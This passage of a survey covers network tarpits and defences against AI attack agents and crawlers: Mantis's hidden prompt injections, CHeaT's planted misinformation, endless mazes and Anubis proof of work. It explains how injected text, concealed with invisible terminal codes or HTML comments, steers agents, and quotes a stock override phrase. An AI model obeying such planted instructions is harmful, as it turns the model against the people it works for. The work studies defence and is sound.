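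Several states had passed similar laws, with the film industry's support, to stop people from stealing content such as cable television. An official of the Motion Picture Association of America told Hulme that the laws were about theft and that nobody would go to jail for using a firewall. The association offered to recommend that states add the words "intent to defraud". Liston thought he would still be breaking the law, and he wanted it rewritten or repealed. He made no money from LaBrea and didn't want to pay a lawyer to find out whether he could give it away.

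CITP's *LaBrea Unavailable Due To Illinois SuperDMCA*, a post on a Princeton University blog, suggested that legislators had probably banned LaBrea by accident. No court had decided whether the Illinois law covered the program. Other people continued to use it, and one organisation confirmed to Alt and colleagues that it was still running LaBrea in 2014.

### Finding tarpits from outside

A scanner that can recognise a tarpit can skip it. Alt and colleagues built a program called Degreaser to find out how easy tarpits were to recognise. Degreaser needs only a few packets to do this, whereas an AI agent may recognise a decoy by reading its contents.

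Degreaser sends a SYN packet and looks at two features of the reply. One is the receive window, which by default is ten bytes in LaBrea and five in a similar tarpit for the Linux firewall. The other is the list of TCP options, extra settings that two machines normally agree on when they connect. Both tarpits leave this list empty. In recorded traffic from an internet exchange and a university department, about 99.7% of connections had an initial window larger than 512 bytes, and at most 0.5% had no options. Degreaser suspects a tarpit if the window is below 20 bytes and the reply has no options, ignoring one that network equipment sometimes adds in transit.

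Degreaser sends further packets to distinguish tarpits from real machines that look the same. If the window is ten bytes, it sends nine bytes of data. A real machine acknowledges them, but LaBrea does not reply. Degreaser then sends a window probe, which LaBrea answers only in its long-lasting mode. The test takes one connection per address and does not rely on response times, which vary too much.

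Degreaser made no mistakes on a test network. Its accuracy on the internet is less certain, because Alt and colleagues had few ways to check the results. They inspected a random sample by hand, and it behaved as expected. They also emailed the owners of suspected tarpits and heard back from two in just over two weeks. One only opened a support ticket, and the other confirmed that it was running LaBrea.

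In May 2014, researchers probed about 20 million addresses over 30 days, including at least one in every block of 256 in use on the internet. They found 1,451 suspicious addresses, searched more closely around them, and identified 107 networks in 29 countries with over 215,000 fake machines. Universities owned 51 of the networks. The real total may be higher, since one probe can easily miss a tarpit that covers only part of a block. Still, 215,000 is only 0.6% of the number of addresses that would have been needed to stop Code Red.

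The fake machines also misled researchers. Some internet surveys estimate how many addresses are in use by sending each one a short message and counting the replies. LaBrea answers such messages to make its fake machines more convincing, so these surveys recorded the tarpit networks as full. In one block of 65,536 addresses, tarpits took up 23% of the block and accounted for every part that looked occupied. In another region, the only addresses that seemed to be in use were 4,096 fake ones. Officials use these surveys to judge how quickly the internet is running out of addresses. The overall error was small because tarpits were a small part of the whole, but anyone studying one of those regions would have been badly misled. LaBrea's design assumes that all traffic to an unused address is hostile, which was not true of these surveys.

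A tarpit can evade Degreaser by copying the visitor's TCP options, which is easy, and starting with a normal window that it reduces gradually over several packets. It would then have to keep track of each connection's progress, so it would lose part of the advantage that let LaBrea run on so few resources.

Other tarpits imitate a particular service. SSH is a protocol for logging in to computers remotely, and attackers constantly try to guess SSH passwords. The protocol lets a server send any number of lines of text before it states its version. *Endlessh* (Wellons, 2019) describes a program that sends a random line every ten seconds and never states its version. Wellons ran it on the standard SSH port and moved the real service to another one. At one point it held 1,378 clients, using 78 bytes of its own memory for each, plus what the operating system needed to keep the connection open.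 Some clients stayed for weeks. Wellons considered making the delays look more like ordinary network trouble but decided against it, because it wouldn't help against attackers with a hard timeout, and the others were "pretty dumb" and got stuck anyway.

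## 2024 to 2025: the first traps built for AI attackers

LaBrea and Endlessh hold a scanner by exploiting the rules of a network protocol. An AI agent also reads the text a server sends and uses it to choose its next step, so a defender can try to keep it busy with false information. Several researchers published versions of this idea in late 2024. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes how Reworr and Volkov planted text that made AI agents reveal themselves, and how Heckel and Weller showed that planted text could disrupt an attack. Mantis, the system for which Pasquini and colleagues built their endless folder tree, appeared at about the same time. CHeaT, a collection of 15 techniques from Ben-Gurion University, followed in August 2025.

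The developers tested both systems on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Planted traps later stopped working on newer models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that attackers succeeded in 29 of 60 cases with 13 traps in place, the same number as with no defence.

### How Mantis trapped an agent

Mantis adds a decoy service to a machine, next to the real ones. Pasquini and colleagues tested a decoy file server that accepted anonymous visitors and a decoy login page vulnerable to SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a form. The login page showed a database error from the start, as a hint that the attack would work. Both flaws are common in hacking exercises, and models learn much of what they know about hacking from published material on those exercises. Mantis could also add a hidden note to the decoy's banner, the line that shows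 a service's name and version, to say that the service was vulnerable. Pasquini and colleagues compared such decoys to a supernormal stimulus, a term from animal behaviour research for an exaggerated signal that attracts an animal more strongly than the real thing.

The decoy behaved like an ordinary service until the agent broke in. The break-in served to confirm the agent's harmful intent, because a visitor who exploits a flaw probably means harm. Pasquini and colleagues also found that an agent was easier to steer once it had made some progress. An anonymous login is weaker evidence of harmful intent than an SQL injection, because public file servers have long accepted such logins and a harmless agent might try one too.

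After the break-in, Mantis hid a prompt injection in the server's reply. A prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Mantis put this message between two terminal control codes that make text invisible. On web pages, it also put the message in a comment, which browsers don't display. A person would see a normal reply, but the agent read the raw text with the message in it. The message told the agent that it had almost succeeded and should connect to a hidden file server on another port. Wording that fitted the agent's goal worked better than the familiar "Ignore all previous instructions".

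The hidden server held the endless folder tree. Each time the agent listed a folder, another invisible message said that the critical data must be there and that the agent should keep looking.

The developers used trial and error to find ways to keep agents inside. They first filled the tree with large files of random but human-like text, but an agent had to leave the file-transfer session to read a downloaded file, and sometimes it then went on to another task. Long folder listings worked better. Mantis could return thousands of folders at once, which would have made any human suspicious, but the agents carried on. The developers chose the old File Transfer Protocol (FTP) because it offers few commands. Over SSH, an agent could search the whole tree with a single command, but the developers found they could prevent this by having the server reply "command not found" to everything except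 listing a folder and moving to another one. They saw no agent turn back once it was inside the tree.

Mantis also had a second mode, which used hidden messages to break into the attacker's own machine and therefore raised legal and ethical problems.

### Three agents and three easy machines

Pasquini and colleagues defended three practice machines from Hack The Box, a company that hosts targets for people learning to break into computers. Each machine contained a secret string, called a flag, which an attacker had to retrieve to prove a break-in. Hack The Box rated all three "very easy" because each ran a service that let visitors in without proper authentication. Such machines are a hard test for a decoy because an agent can quickly find the real flaw. Harder machines would have shown little, because the agents couldn't break into them anyway. With no defence in place, the best agent failed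 all five attempts on each of two harder machines.

The researchers used the only three attacking agents with public code that they could find. PentestGPT originally gave advice to human testers, so the researchers added a component that turned the advice into commands. AutoPenAgent already worked alone. HackingBuddyGPT was designed to gain extra rights on a machine it could already use, and they extended it to carry out a full attack. All three ran on GPT-4o, and the first two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers ran each setup ten times, for at most 30 rounds per run.

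Mantis won a run only if the agent failed to capture the flag and also did what the trap was designed to make it do. For the tarpit, that meant staying inside until the rounds ran out. Across both modes, Mantis won about 95% of runs, and the agents captured the flag in fewer than 3%. In the tarpit mode, with the file server as the decoy, the agents stayed trapped in 143 of 150 runs and captured the flag in five. Without a defence, the same agents captured it in 134 of 150.

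Agents usually reached the file-server trap after about four rounds, often before they could have exploited the real flaw. The login page worked slightly less well: PentestGPT stayed trapped in 53 of 60 runs when the page led to the tarpit. Agents sometimes got the database command wrong, couldn't get in and moved on to the real service without receiving the hidden message. Pasquini and colleagues name this as the main cause of Mantis's failures.

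The effect was large, but an agent that entered the trap after four rounds had only 26 left, so the tests can't show whether it would have turned back in round 100. The trap also repeated its instructions with every listing, so it is unclear whether the agents kept exploring because of the instructions or would have done so anyway. If they were following the instructions, the trap was bound to weaken as models improved. Two years after Mantis, Pasquini and colleagues wrote in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions.

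### Why some agents paid less

Pasquini and colleagues measured what the tarpit cost an attacker by running the three agents on GPT-4o and stopping each one after ten rounds inside. When they varied the number of folders per level, the number of calls to the model hardly changed, but the bill rose with the length of the listings.

The increase depended on how the agent handled its history. Suppose a listing has 500 folders and each line takes 30 tokens, for a total of 15,000. An agent that puts its five most recent results into every prompt, as PentestGPT did, sends one listing in the first round, two in the second, and five in each round from the fifth on. That makes 40 listings over ten rounds, or 600,000 tokens. An agent that summarises each result, as AutoPenAgent did, reads each listing once, which takes 150,000 tokens over ten rounds, and afterwards carries only a short summary. HackingBuddyGPT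 cut its prompt off at a fixed length. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, for example, it would read at most 40,000 tokens in ten rounds, however long the listings were.

At the Opus 5.5 input price of $4 per million tokens, the three agents in this example would lose $2.40, 60 cents and 16 cents. None of these bills grows with the square of the number of rounds, because none of the agents keeps its full history. A defender could still raise the first two bills by making the listings longer, but not the third, because that agent's prompt has a fixed limit. Cutting off the prompt at that limit can also remove a password or an address that the agent found earlier.

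### False leads, loops and pointless work

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, relied much less on hidden instructions. Their tool, CHeaT, writes misleading text into places that an intruder is likely to read, such as log files, file names, service banners and the comments in web pages. Only one of its 15 techniques needs prompt injection. Most of the others give the agent false information so that it draws the wrong conclusion. Some techniques hide real flaws, some detect agents, one tries to make the model refuse to continue, and several waste the agent's resources.

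One of these floods the agent with false leads. A log file might list a dozen famous vulnerabilities that the machine doesn't have. PentestGPT kept a list of possible tasks and added new leads without checking whether they were real, so the list filled with attacks that couldn't work.

Another trap exploits the size of a command's output. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues lured PentestGPT into listing every file it had permission to change on a system, more than 2,000 in all. The list stayed in the agent's history, and every later step took 60 times as long. A harness that deletes old tool results, as some now do, would have limited the slowdown to a few steps.

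Files can also refer to one another in a circle. In CHeaT's example, the first file points to a second for the secret credentials. The second gives a username and points to a third for the password, and the third lists the password as moved to the first. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo recognised the loop but kept following it, explaining that they had to "double check" the files. When PentestGPT ran on GPT-4o, it began to hallucinate hidden files after three loops and hidden credentials after eight. An agent may then waste further steps looking for files and credentials that don't exist.

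Pointless computation uses up the attacker's processor time. A defender might plant a note saying that an account has a weak password from a well-known list, and the agent then starts a program that tries the whole list. The three attack tools that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues examined would all use computing power on such a task if the target seemed valuable enough. This uses few tokens, because the model does nothing while the program runs. Unlike in proof of work, the defender has no answer to check, because none exists.

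Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested how far an agent would follow a bad path without being told to. They gave PentestGPT access to a file server with many ordinary folders and one called "private_docs", which contained 250 more folders, nested one inside another and all with tempting names. In 20 trials, the agent consistently went down to the last folder. The agents in Mantis may therefore have kept exploring even without the hidden messages, at least if the folders had tempting names.

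This is called a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. A breadth-first search would look into each ordinary folder before going deeper into any of them, so it would lose only a step or two to the trap at first. Depth-first search is reasonable when branches are short, but a defender can make one branch as long as they like. At one folder per round, an agent with the 30-round limit from the Mantis tests would have stopped about an eighth of the way down. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues suspected that the agent's own history encouraged this kind of search, because the model continues the straight line of earlier steps recorded there.

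### Eleven defended machines

CHeaT's developers first tested how often a single piece of planted text would work. They wrote 249 misleading statements and inserted each into 17 kinds of material, such as web pages and configuration files, making 4,233 test items. Three attack tools read the items, each running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Between 55% and 68% of the items worked, depending on the model.

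For most techniques, however, an item counted as a success once the false statement appeared in the agent's summary of its findings, even though an agent can note a false lead and still break in. Flooding with false leads scored highest, probably because each item contained so many false statements that some were bound to get into the summary.

The same test gave an early sign that prompt injection would be a poor basis for traps. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues repeated it with the false statements framed as instructions to the model. This helped a few techniques but made most less effective, often because the model or the company's filters detected an attempt at manipulation. They concluded that injection might not be reliable in the long term and that plain misinformation would keep working for longer.

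Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then used PentestGPT with GPT-4o to run complete attacks on 11 practice machines. The agent attacked each machine three times without a defence and three times with ten planted items, chosen at random from the most effective combinations. It never got into a defended machine, so they reported a 100% success rate for the defence.

Even without traps, this agent gained initial access in only 14 of 33 runs, on seven of the 11 machines, so some machines needed no defence against it. On the two hardest, it failed at every stage. The traps' effect is therefore best measured as a drop from 14 successes in 33 runs to none in 33. The difference is still clear, but it comes from one agent running on one model.

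It is harder to say how much of the protection came from wasted effort. The planted items could include statements that the machine had no vulnerabilities, which might make an agent give up early and save its owner money. But Ayzenshteyn and colleagues observed that fake vulnerabilities, credentials and web directories lengthened the agent's task list, with a lasting effect on its performance. This suggests that false leads provided much of the protection.

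### Ten thousand tokens of distraction

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested whether an attacker could solve this problem by using a model that can read more text. They gave PentestGPT a task list with one obviously valuable entry, logging in with already verified credentials. They then added irrelevant tasks, such as checking fictitious ports and fake vulnerabilities, and recorded which task the agent chose after each addition.

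With no distractions, the agent always chose correctly. After about 10,000 tokens of distractions, or roughly 60 tasks, it chose correctly only around 20% of the time. None of the models had run out of space. The distractions took up 8% of GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window and 0.5% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's two-million-token window. Gemini had by far the largest window, but it struggled to choose the right task and got worse as the list grew.

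This is stronger evidence of harm from junk text than Anthropic's general description of context rot, because the task came from a real attacking agent. However, it measures only a single choice, and an agent that chooses wrongly can choose again. If each choice were independent, an agent that was right 20% of the time would need five choices on average to reach the valuable task. In practice, its depth-first habit might keep it on a false lead for many steps before it chose again. Such a trap can therefore delay an attack for a long time without necessarily stopping it.

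### Attackers who know about the traps

CHeaT is public, so attackers can prepare for it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. They gave the agent a warning with each item it read, along with excerpts from their paper or examples of similar traps. They also put a warning in its standing instructions, and tried PAT, an automatically optimised text that other researchers had developed to protect models against manipulation. In another version, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples, half of which contained traps. Finally, they combined the detectors by majority vote.

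An agent that treats everything as a trap will avoid every trap but also ignore the genuine information it needs. The researchers therefore measured the false-positive rate, the share of genuine items that the agent wrongly treated as traps. About 84% of traps worked on GPT-4o when it had no preparation. Each cell in the table gives the false-positive rate first, then the share of traps that still worked.

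| Attacker's preparation | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from the paper | 9% / 78% | 8% / 49% | 41% / 36% | 2% / 52% |
| Examples of traps | 8% / 74% | 50% / 12% | 66% / 17% | 2% / 72% |
| Warning in standing instructions | 94% / 1% | 44% / 15% | 40% / 17% | 29% / 21% |
| PAT | 99% / under 1% | 42% / 14% | 40% / 19% | 21% / 24% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% / 11% | Not available | 4% / 80% | 56% / 15% |
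| Majority of detectors | 25% / 14% | 31% / 23% | 35% / 23% | 19% / 30% |

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues concluded that an attacking agent faces a dilemma: "Total skepticism leads to paralysis, while trust invites exploitation." Their best evidence is in the GPT-4o column, where excerpts from the paper made almost no difference, while a warning in the standing instructions made the agent reject 94% of honest items. The test was fairly easy for the attacker because the test items were only reworded versions of the training examples. An attacker would probably do worse against unfamiliar traps.

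The evidence for paralysis is weaker on the other models. The same warning made Llama reject 29% of honest items and cut the share of traps that worked to 21%. The figures with PAT were 21% and 24%. Even on GPT-4o, the majority vote left the agent with three-quarters of the honest information. Losing the rest makes an agent less capable, but the researchers didn't test whether it makes the agent useless. They scored the prepared attackers on separate items and never ran them through a complete attack. In a real attack, an agent that ignores one honest log entry may learn the same fact from another source.

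They answered the majority-vote result by pointing out that the chance of catching an agent rises with each trap it meets. If each trap works 14% of the time, an agent that meets ten has a 78% chance of falling for at least one. By the same arithmetic, though, preparation helps the attacker enormously. An unprepared agent, which falls for each trap 84% of the time, would get past all ten about once in 87 million attempts, while a prepared one, at 14%, would do so in 22% of attempts.

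To include false positives in this estimate, suppose that the attack also needs five particular facts and that the agent rejects each with a probability of 25%. It keeps all five in 24% of attempts, so it avoids the traps and keeps the facts in about 5%, or one attempt in 20. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, measured a median cost of $4.20 per practice machine for a newer agent, so 20 attempts would cost about $84. The claim of paralysis does hold for an agent that rejects 94% of honest facts, because it would keep all five less than once in a million attempts.

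These chances aren't independent, because a second attempt meets the same traps and may fail in the same way. That makes the attacker's position worse than the estimate suggests, but an agent can also believe one false statement and still succeed. The estimate does show that the dilemma depends on how well a model can tell traps from genuine data. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues measured this ability in four models from 2024. A model that is better at it can lower both figures at once.

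### Would the weaknesses last?

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected their methods to keep working because they thought the weaknesses come from how language models are built and trained. A model predicts the next token from patterns in its training data, has no separate way to check what it reads, and always produces some output, even when it lacks the facts. They also attributed depth-first search to the models' design, because a model that writes one token after another tends to pursue one line of thought without reconsidering it. They thought newer reasoning models would do the same. Of the 15 techniques, 11 rely on misinformation, which they considered hard to counter in a model of any size.

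Planted traps later failed, which counts against the general prediction, but the depth-first habit has lasted longer. Deng and colleagues studied 200 failed attacks by five agents and found that in many of them the agent had committed too early to one path or forgotten what it had learned. They traced this to agents' inability to estimate how hard a task is while working on it, a fault they judged largely independent of the model. In one case, PentestGPT extracted password hashes and tried 47 times to crack them, although the machine had a flaw that made cracking unnecessary. Defenders who plant hopeless password-cracking tasks rely on this persistence.

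They then changed the harness. The new version, PentestGPT v2, keeps a tree of possible attacks and estimates the difficulty of each branch from the probable number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, the context already used and the past success rate. The agent leaves branches that seem too hard. It went 5.1 steps deep on average before changing path, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT, and explored more than twice as many branches. On the machine with the password hashes, repeated failures led it to look for another way in, and it found the flaw.

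This weakens the argument that depth-first search follows from writing one token at a time, since software around the same kind of model can reduce it. The software did not eliminate the problem, however. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested PentestGPT v2 and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on ten recent practice machines. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and could use up to 20 million tokens per machine. Both often used up their tokens repeatedly attempting the same thing, or stopped before trying other paths. Li and colleagues built a system in which a separate agent reviews each failure and helps decide whether to fix the attempt or try another path. This system completed 48% of the subtasks, compared with 36% for PentestGPT v2 and 34% for Claude Code.

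These machines contained misleading paths, but nobody had designed them to hold an AI agent for as long as possible. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that their agent had little protection against convincing decoys because it couldn't tell them from real vulnerable services. PentestGPT v2 abandons a branch largely because its attempts keep failing. In an endless folder tree, every command succeeds and every listing contains something new to open, so the agent's success rate would stay high even though it was making no progress.

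## 2025 to 2026: endless mazes and proof of work against AI crawlers

While researchers built traps for AI agents that carry out attacks, website owners began to set them for crawlers. A crawler keeps a list of web addresses, downloads the page at each one and adds the links it finds to the list. AI companies use crawlers to collect text for training models and for search. Unlike an AI agent, which reads a page and decides what to do next, a crawler follows fixed rules and needs no language model to read pages as they arrive. Its owner pays for bandwidth, storage and processor time, but not for tokens. Junk text can't lead it to make a bad decision, so a trap can only give it more addresses to visit or make each visit slower or more expensive.

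### Why owners turned to traps

Site owners can use robots.txt, a file at the root of the site, to tell named crawlers which parts they may visit and to set a minimum wait between pages. Compliance is voluntary. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 crawlers on 36 websites over 40 days. On one busy site, they tried three versions of the file for two weeks each, and crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some violations probably came from impostors using a well-known crawler's name. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) cites an analysis in which the largest companies' crawlers generally obeyed robots.txt, while several other AI applications did not do so consistently.

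*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports the load that crawlers put on git.kernel.org, which publishes the source code of Linux. Anyone can copy the project's whole history, about 1.48 million recorded changes, with one command, but the crawlers request a web page for each change instead. They do this in each of 922 copies of the project that share most of their history, which makes about 1.4 billion pages, before counting other views of the same changes. The site receives about six million such requests a day, and about two million get past its defences. Producing pages for crawlers fully occupies 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores, which is more work than it does for all its legitimate visitors. Each page therefore takes roughly 0.6 seconds of processor time.

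Blocking stopped working as the crawlers adapted. Ryabitsev first blocked them by name, then by address, then by whole network. They came back through millions of home and mobile connections, each making four or five requests and never appearing again. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that a database of museum donors received 3.6 million requests in one day from 361,844 addresses, about ten from each. Limiting requests per address does little against such traffic, and *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) found that rate limiting could no longer cope with the volume. Limiting requests across the whole site also affects people. The owner of a home code server, writing on vulpinecitrus.info in late 2025, allowed three requests per second to the busiest projects and found that ordinary visitors could barely open them.

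When a site blocks a crawler, the crawler's operator also learns that something is wrong. Gergely Nagy, who wrote the maze Iocaine, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that when he sent error pages, some crawlers returned in greater numbers and better disguised. When he sent junk with a success code instead, they took it and behaved a little better.

### Nepenthes, Iocaine and AI Labyrinth

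A developer called Aaron released Nepenthes, a tarpit named after a carnivorous plant, in January 2025. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, he began planning it soon after Facebook's crawler passed 30 million hits on his site. A website owner links to Nepenthes from an ordinary page. Nepenthes then generates a maze of pages on request, each of which links only to more pages in the maze.

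The text comes from a Markov chain. The program counts how often each word follows another in a sample text, then picks each next word at random according to those counts. This takes very little computing and produces text that reads normally for a few words at a time. Nepenthes also sends each page in small pieces with delays, much as OpenBSD's spamd slowed its replies to spammers. The delays do little to slow a crawler that downloads from thousands of sites at once.

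Iocaine also dates from January 2025. According to the documentation for version 2.0.0, it gives crawlers junk that takes few resources to generate, without trying to slow them down. It works with a reverse proxy, a program that receives all requests for a website and passes them on. In recent versions, the proxy first sends each request to Iocaine. If the request looks legitimate, Iocaine returns a code that tells the proxy to fetch the real page. Otherwise, it returns a junk page with about a dozen links to more junk.

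Iocaine identifies crawlers with a few simple checks. It looks for the names of known AI crawlers, and for visitors that claim to be Chrome or Firefox but leave out information that those browsers send. It also puts a marker, a string that appears nowhere else on the site, into every link in the maze. A visitor that requests an address with the marker must have got that address from the maze, directly or from another crawler, so Iocaine can recognise the visitor even if it comes from a new connection and uses a real browser. Nagy said these checks catch 99% of crawlers.

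Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a maze that its customers can switch on with one setting. At the time, AI crawlers sent more than 50 billion requests a day to its network, just under 1% of the total. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that an open-source language model writes the maze's pages in advance and Cloudflare stores them, so it doesn't have to run the model for each request. When Cloudflare suspects a crawler of ignoring a site's rules, it puts hidden links to the maze in the site's real pages.

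Cloudflare took several precautions. People and crawlers that Cloudflare has verified shouldn't receive the links, which are invisible to people anyway. Each maze page carries an instruction to search engines not to index it, so it shouldn't harm the site's search ranking. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare didn't want to spread false information. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, adds that the links have "nofollow" tags requesting that crawlers not follow them.

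Cloudflare also uses the maze to identify crawlers. It reasons that no person would go four links deep into irrelevant text, so it records visitors that do and uses the data to recognise them on other customers' sites. Cloudflare claims in its announcement that the maze wastes "valuable computational resources" but gives no figure.

### What a maze did for one server

The owner of the home code server measured Iocaine's effect in November 2025. With no protection, the server received about 206,000 requests in a day and failed to answer almost a third of them. Three days later, with Iocaine in front, it answered about 735,000 requests without an error, mostly with junk. The machine's power draw fell from 200 watts to just over 160. The owner put the cost of the extra electricity at about 60 euros a year, so the main benefit was that people could use the server again. Traffic varies from day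 to day, so these figures don't measure the effect precisely.

At the end of the month, however, crawlers that gave a known AI crawler's name were still making more than 900 requests per minute across the owner's six sites, and Iocaine had sent out 38 gigabytes of junk in total. The maze helped because junk pages took the server much less work than real ones. Nagy's own server, with two shared processor cores, could handle about 600 maze requests per second, or roughly three thousandths of a second of processor time each. A page at git.kernel.org took 0.6 seconds, nearly 200 times as long, though the machines differ.

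A maze can overload its own server even when each page takes few resources to serve. Nagy was serving about 30 million junk pages a day at one point, and his record was 70 million. One wave of crawlers entered the maze at about 4,000 requests per second, left 20,000 connections waiting, and knocked him offline for a few hours. He recovered by having the proxy cut off any request that contained the maze's marker. Under the heaviest load, he used the maze to identify and block crawlers instead of wasting more of their time.

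Nagy did drive some crawlers away by sending them code that exploits a flaw in Chrome to freeze the browser. Requests from each address fell from about 100 to about five, and he concluded that the browsers had crashed. Unlike an ordinary maze, this method attacks the visitor's machine.

### How long crawlers stay

Ars Technica reported Aaron's claim that crawlers can "get stuck" in Nepenthes for months. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple crawler would ever finish a maze by running one on a copy of Iocaine and on a normal website with similar pages and the same number of links per page. The crawler finished the normal site after 395 requests. In the maze, each request produced an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the crawler reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests. A crawler of this kind stops in a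 maze only if its operator has set a limit.

Commercial operators don't publish what their crawlers fetch, so outsiders have to infer the crawlers' limits. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) draws its evidence from a website with tens of billions of possible pages, built for a fictitious company. Silvers did nothing to slow or block crawlers, and the site served a billion requests in five months, nearly all for different addresses.

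| Crawler | Pages requested | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million | 137 |
| Meta ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |
| Applebot | 29.7 million | 15,069 |
| Googlebot Mobile | 5.5 million | 1 |

If the busiest crawlers have a limit per site, it is very high. They may apply it to each subdomain, a separately named part of a site such as "archives-1991". Silvers noticed that adding subdomains seemed to attract more traffic, and suspected that many crawlers treat each one as a separate website. The 16 busiest subdomains received between 9.3 and 10.5 million requests each. A limit per subdomain could explain such similar totals, but so could crawlers choosing at random among similar links.

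A high limit makes sense for a crawler that collects code. The owner of the home server calculated that a single copy of Linux on a code site has about 324 billion valid pages. A crawler can't tell a maze from a real code site by size alone, and one that stopped early would miss real pages.

Silvers's site usually replied in about ten milliseconds, so its traffic is little evidence of how long crawlers will wait for slow pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many AI developers use, took far less from a slow maze. Zhang and colleagues found 511 captures of pages from the Nepenthes developer's own maze in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, or about 85 per crawl. Common Crawl must have had some limit, but it is unclear from the figures whether the limit was on pages, depth or time. It had stored 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by Iocaine's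 developer, still far fewer than the millions of requests that commercial crawlers made to Silvers's site.

Developers then filter out most of the junk. Zhang and colleagues ran the archived Nepenthes pages through three public sets of filters for training data, and between 3% and 6% survived. They also searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page, with phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch". Some site owners hope that such text will damage models trained on it, a tactic known as data poisoning. Even when filters remove the text, the crawler has already used resources to download it.

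That effort was small for a large company. One page in Silvers's log was about 23 kilobytes. If that is typical, GPTBot downloaded about 3.5 terabytes in five months, which would fit on a single hard disk. Silvers had to send the same amount using donated computers and bandwidth, and Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed the server at one point. A maze therefore lacks the advantage against crawlers that a tarpit has against AI agents. A crawler downloads each page once, whereas an agent's harness may resend the same page to the model a hundred times after the defender has sent it once.

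### Anubis and the price of a page

Anubis makes a visitor's computer do some work before the page loads. Xe Iaso wrote it after crawlers overloaded a code server, and the company Techaro now develops it. Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the notice visitors see while they wait, claims that the extra work is negligible for one person but "makes scraping much more expensive" at scale. It also calls Anubis a "good enough" placeholder until its developers find better ways to recognise automated browsers.

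Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that Anubis stands in front of a website and challenges every visitor whose user agent string contains "Mozilla". Nearly all browsers include that word, and so do most crawlers, which pretend to be browsers. Anubis sends a page with a short program that makes the visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's, by finding a number that gives a hash with enough leading zeros. Once the browser solves it, Anubis gives it a signed cookie that lets it in for a week without another challenge.

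Anubis counts the zeros as hexadecimal digits, each of which stands for four bits. The default difficulty of 4 takes an average of 65,536 tries. Difficulty 5 takes 16 times as many, about a million, the same as Hashcash's default stamp. Iaso accepted that the scheme would lock out people with text-only browsers, old machines or JavaScript switched off, and was unhappy about it.

In August 2025, Ormandy, in *Anubis*, calculated what the challenges would cost a company that wanted to crawl every protected site. Since one answer is good for a week, the crawler needs one per site per week. Ormandy took the 11,508 people who had starred the project on GitHub as a rough count of the sites. A free virtual machine at Google could compute about two million hashes per second, so it could solve all the challenges in

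11,508 × 2^16 / 2^21 ≈ 360 seconds,

or six minutes per week. Ormandy concluded that the cost was practically zero.

This assumes that a crawler keeps its cookie and uses it for a whole week. The crawlers at git.kernel.org change address after four or five requests, and Ryabitsev says the challenge there depends on the visitor's address, so these crawlers may have to solve it much more often. The table below gives the estimated daily cost of fetching the two million pages that get through, at difficulty 5, if a processor core rents for five cents an hour. The first and last speeds are rough figures from *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026), and the middle one is Ormandy's.

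| How the crawler solves the challenge | Average time | Daily cost, one challenge per page | Daily cost, one per five pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast compiled program | 0.02 seconds | $0.58 | $0.12 |
| Program on Ormandy's free machine | 0.5 seconds | $14 | $2.80 |
| JavaScript in a browser | 2.1 seconds | $58 | $12 |

At the same price, the 14 cores that produce the pages cost about $17 a day. The crawlers spend more than the site only if they run a browser and solve a new challenge at least once every three pages. Even with a challenge for every page, they pay only about three thousandths of a cent per page. Running a browser uses more memory and processor time than solving the puzzle alone, so the true cost is higher than the last row shows. Nagy thinks it is high enough to keep operators from using real browsers all the time.

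Raising the difficulty also burdens legitimate users, the problem that Laurie and Clayton found with email. At difficulty 6, a compiled program would need a third of a second, while a person's browser would need 34 seconds on average. Ryabitsev reports that difficulty 5 already takes a few seconds on a phone and makes it uncomfortably warm.

Anubis nevertheless worked very well at first. According to Iaso, this was because most crawlers couldn't run JavaScript, and those that could usually lacked the modern features that Anubis needs. The amount of computation hardly mattered, because the crawlers never attempted it. Greylisting had stopped much spam for the same reason.

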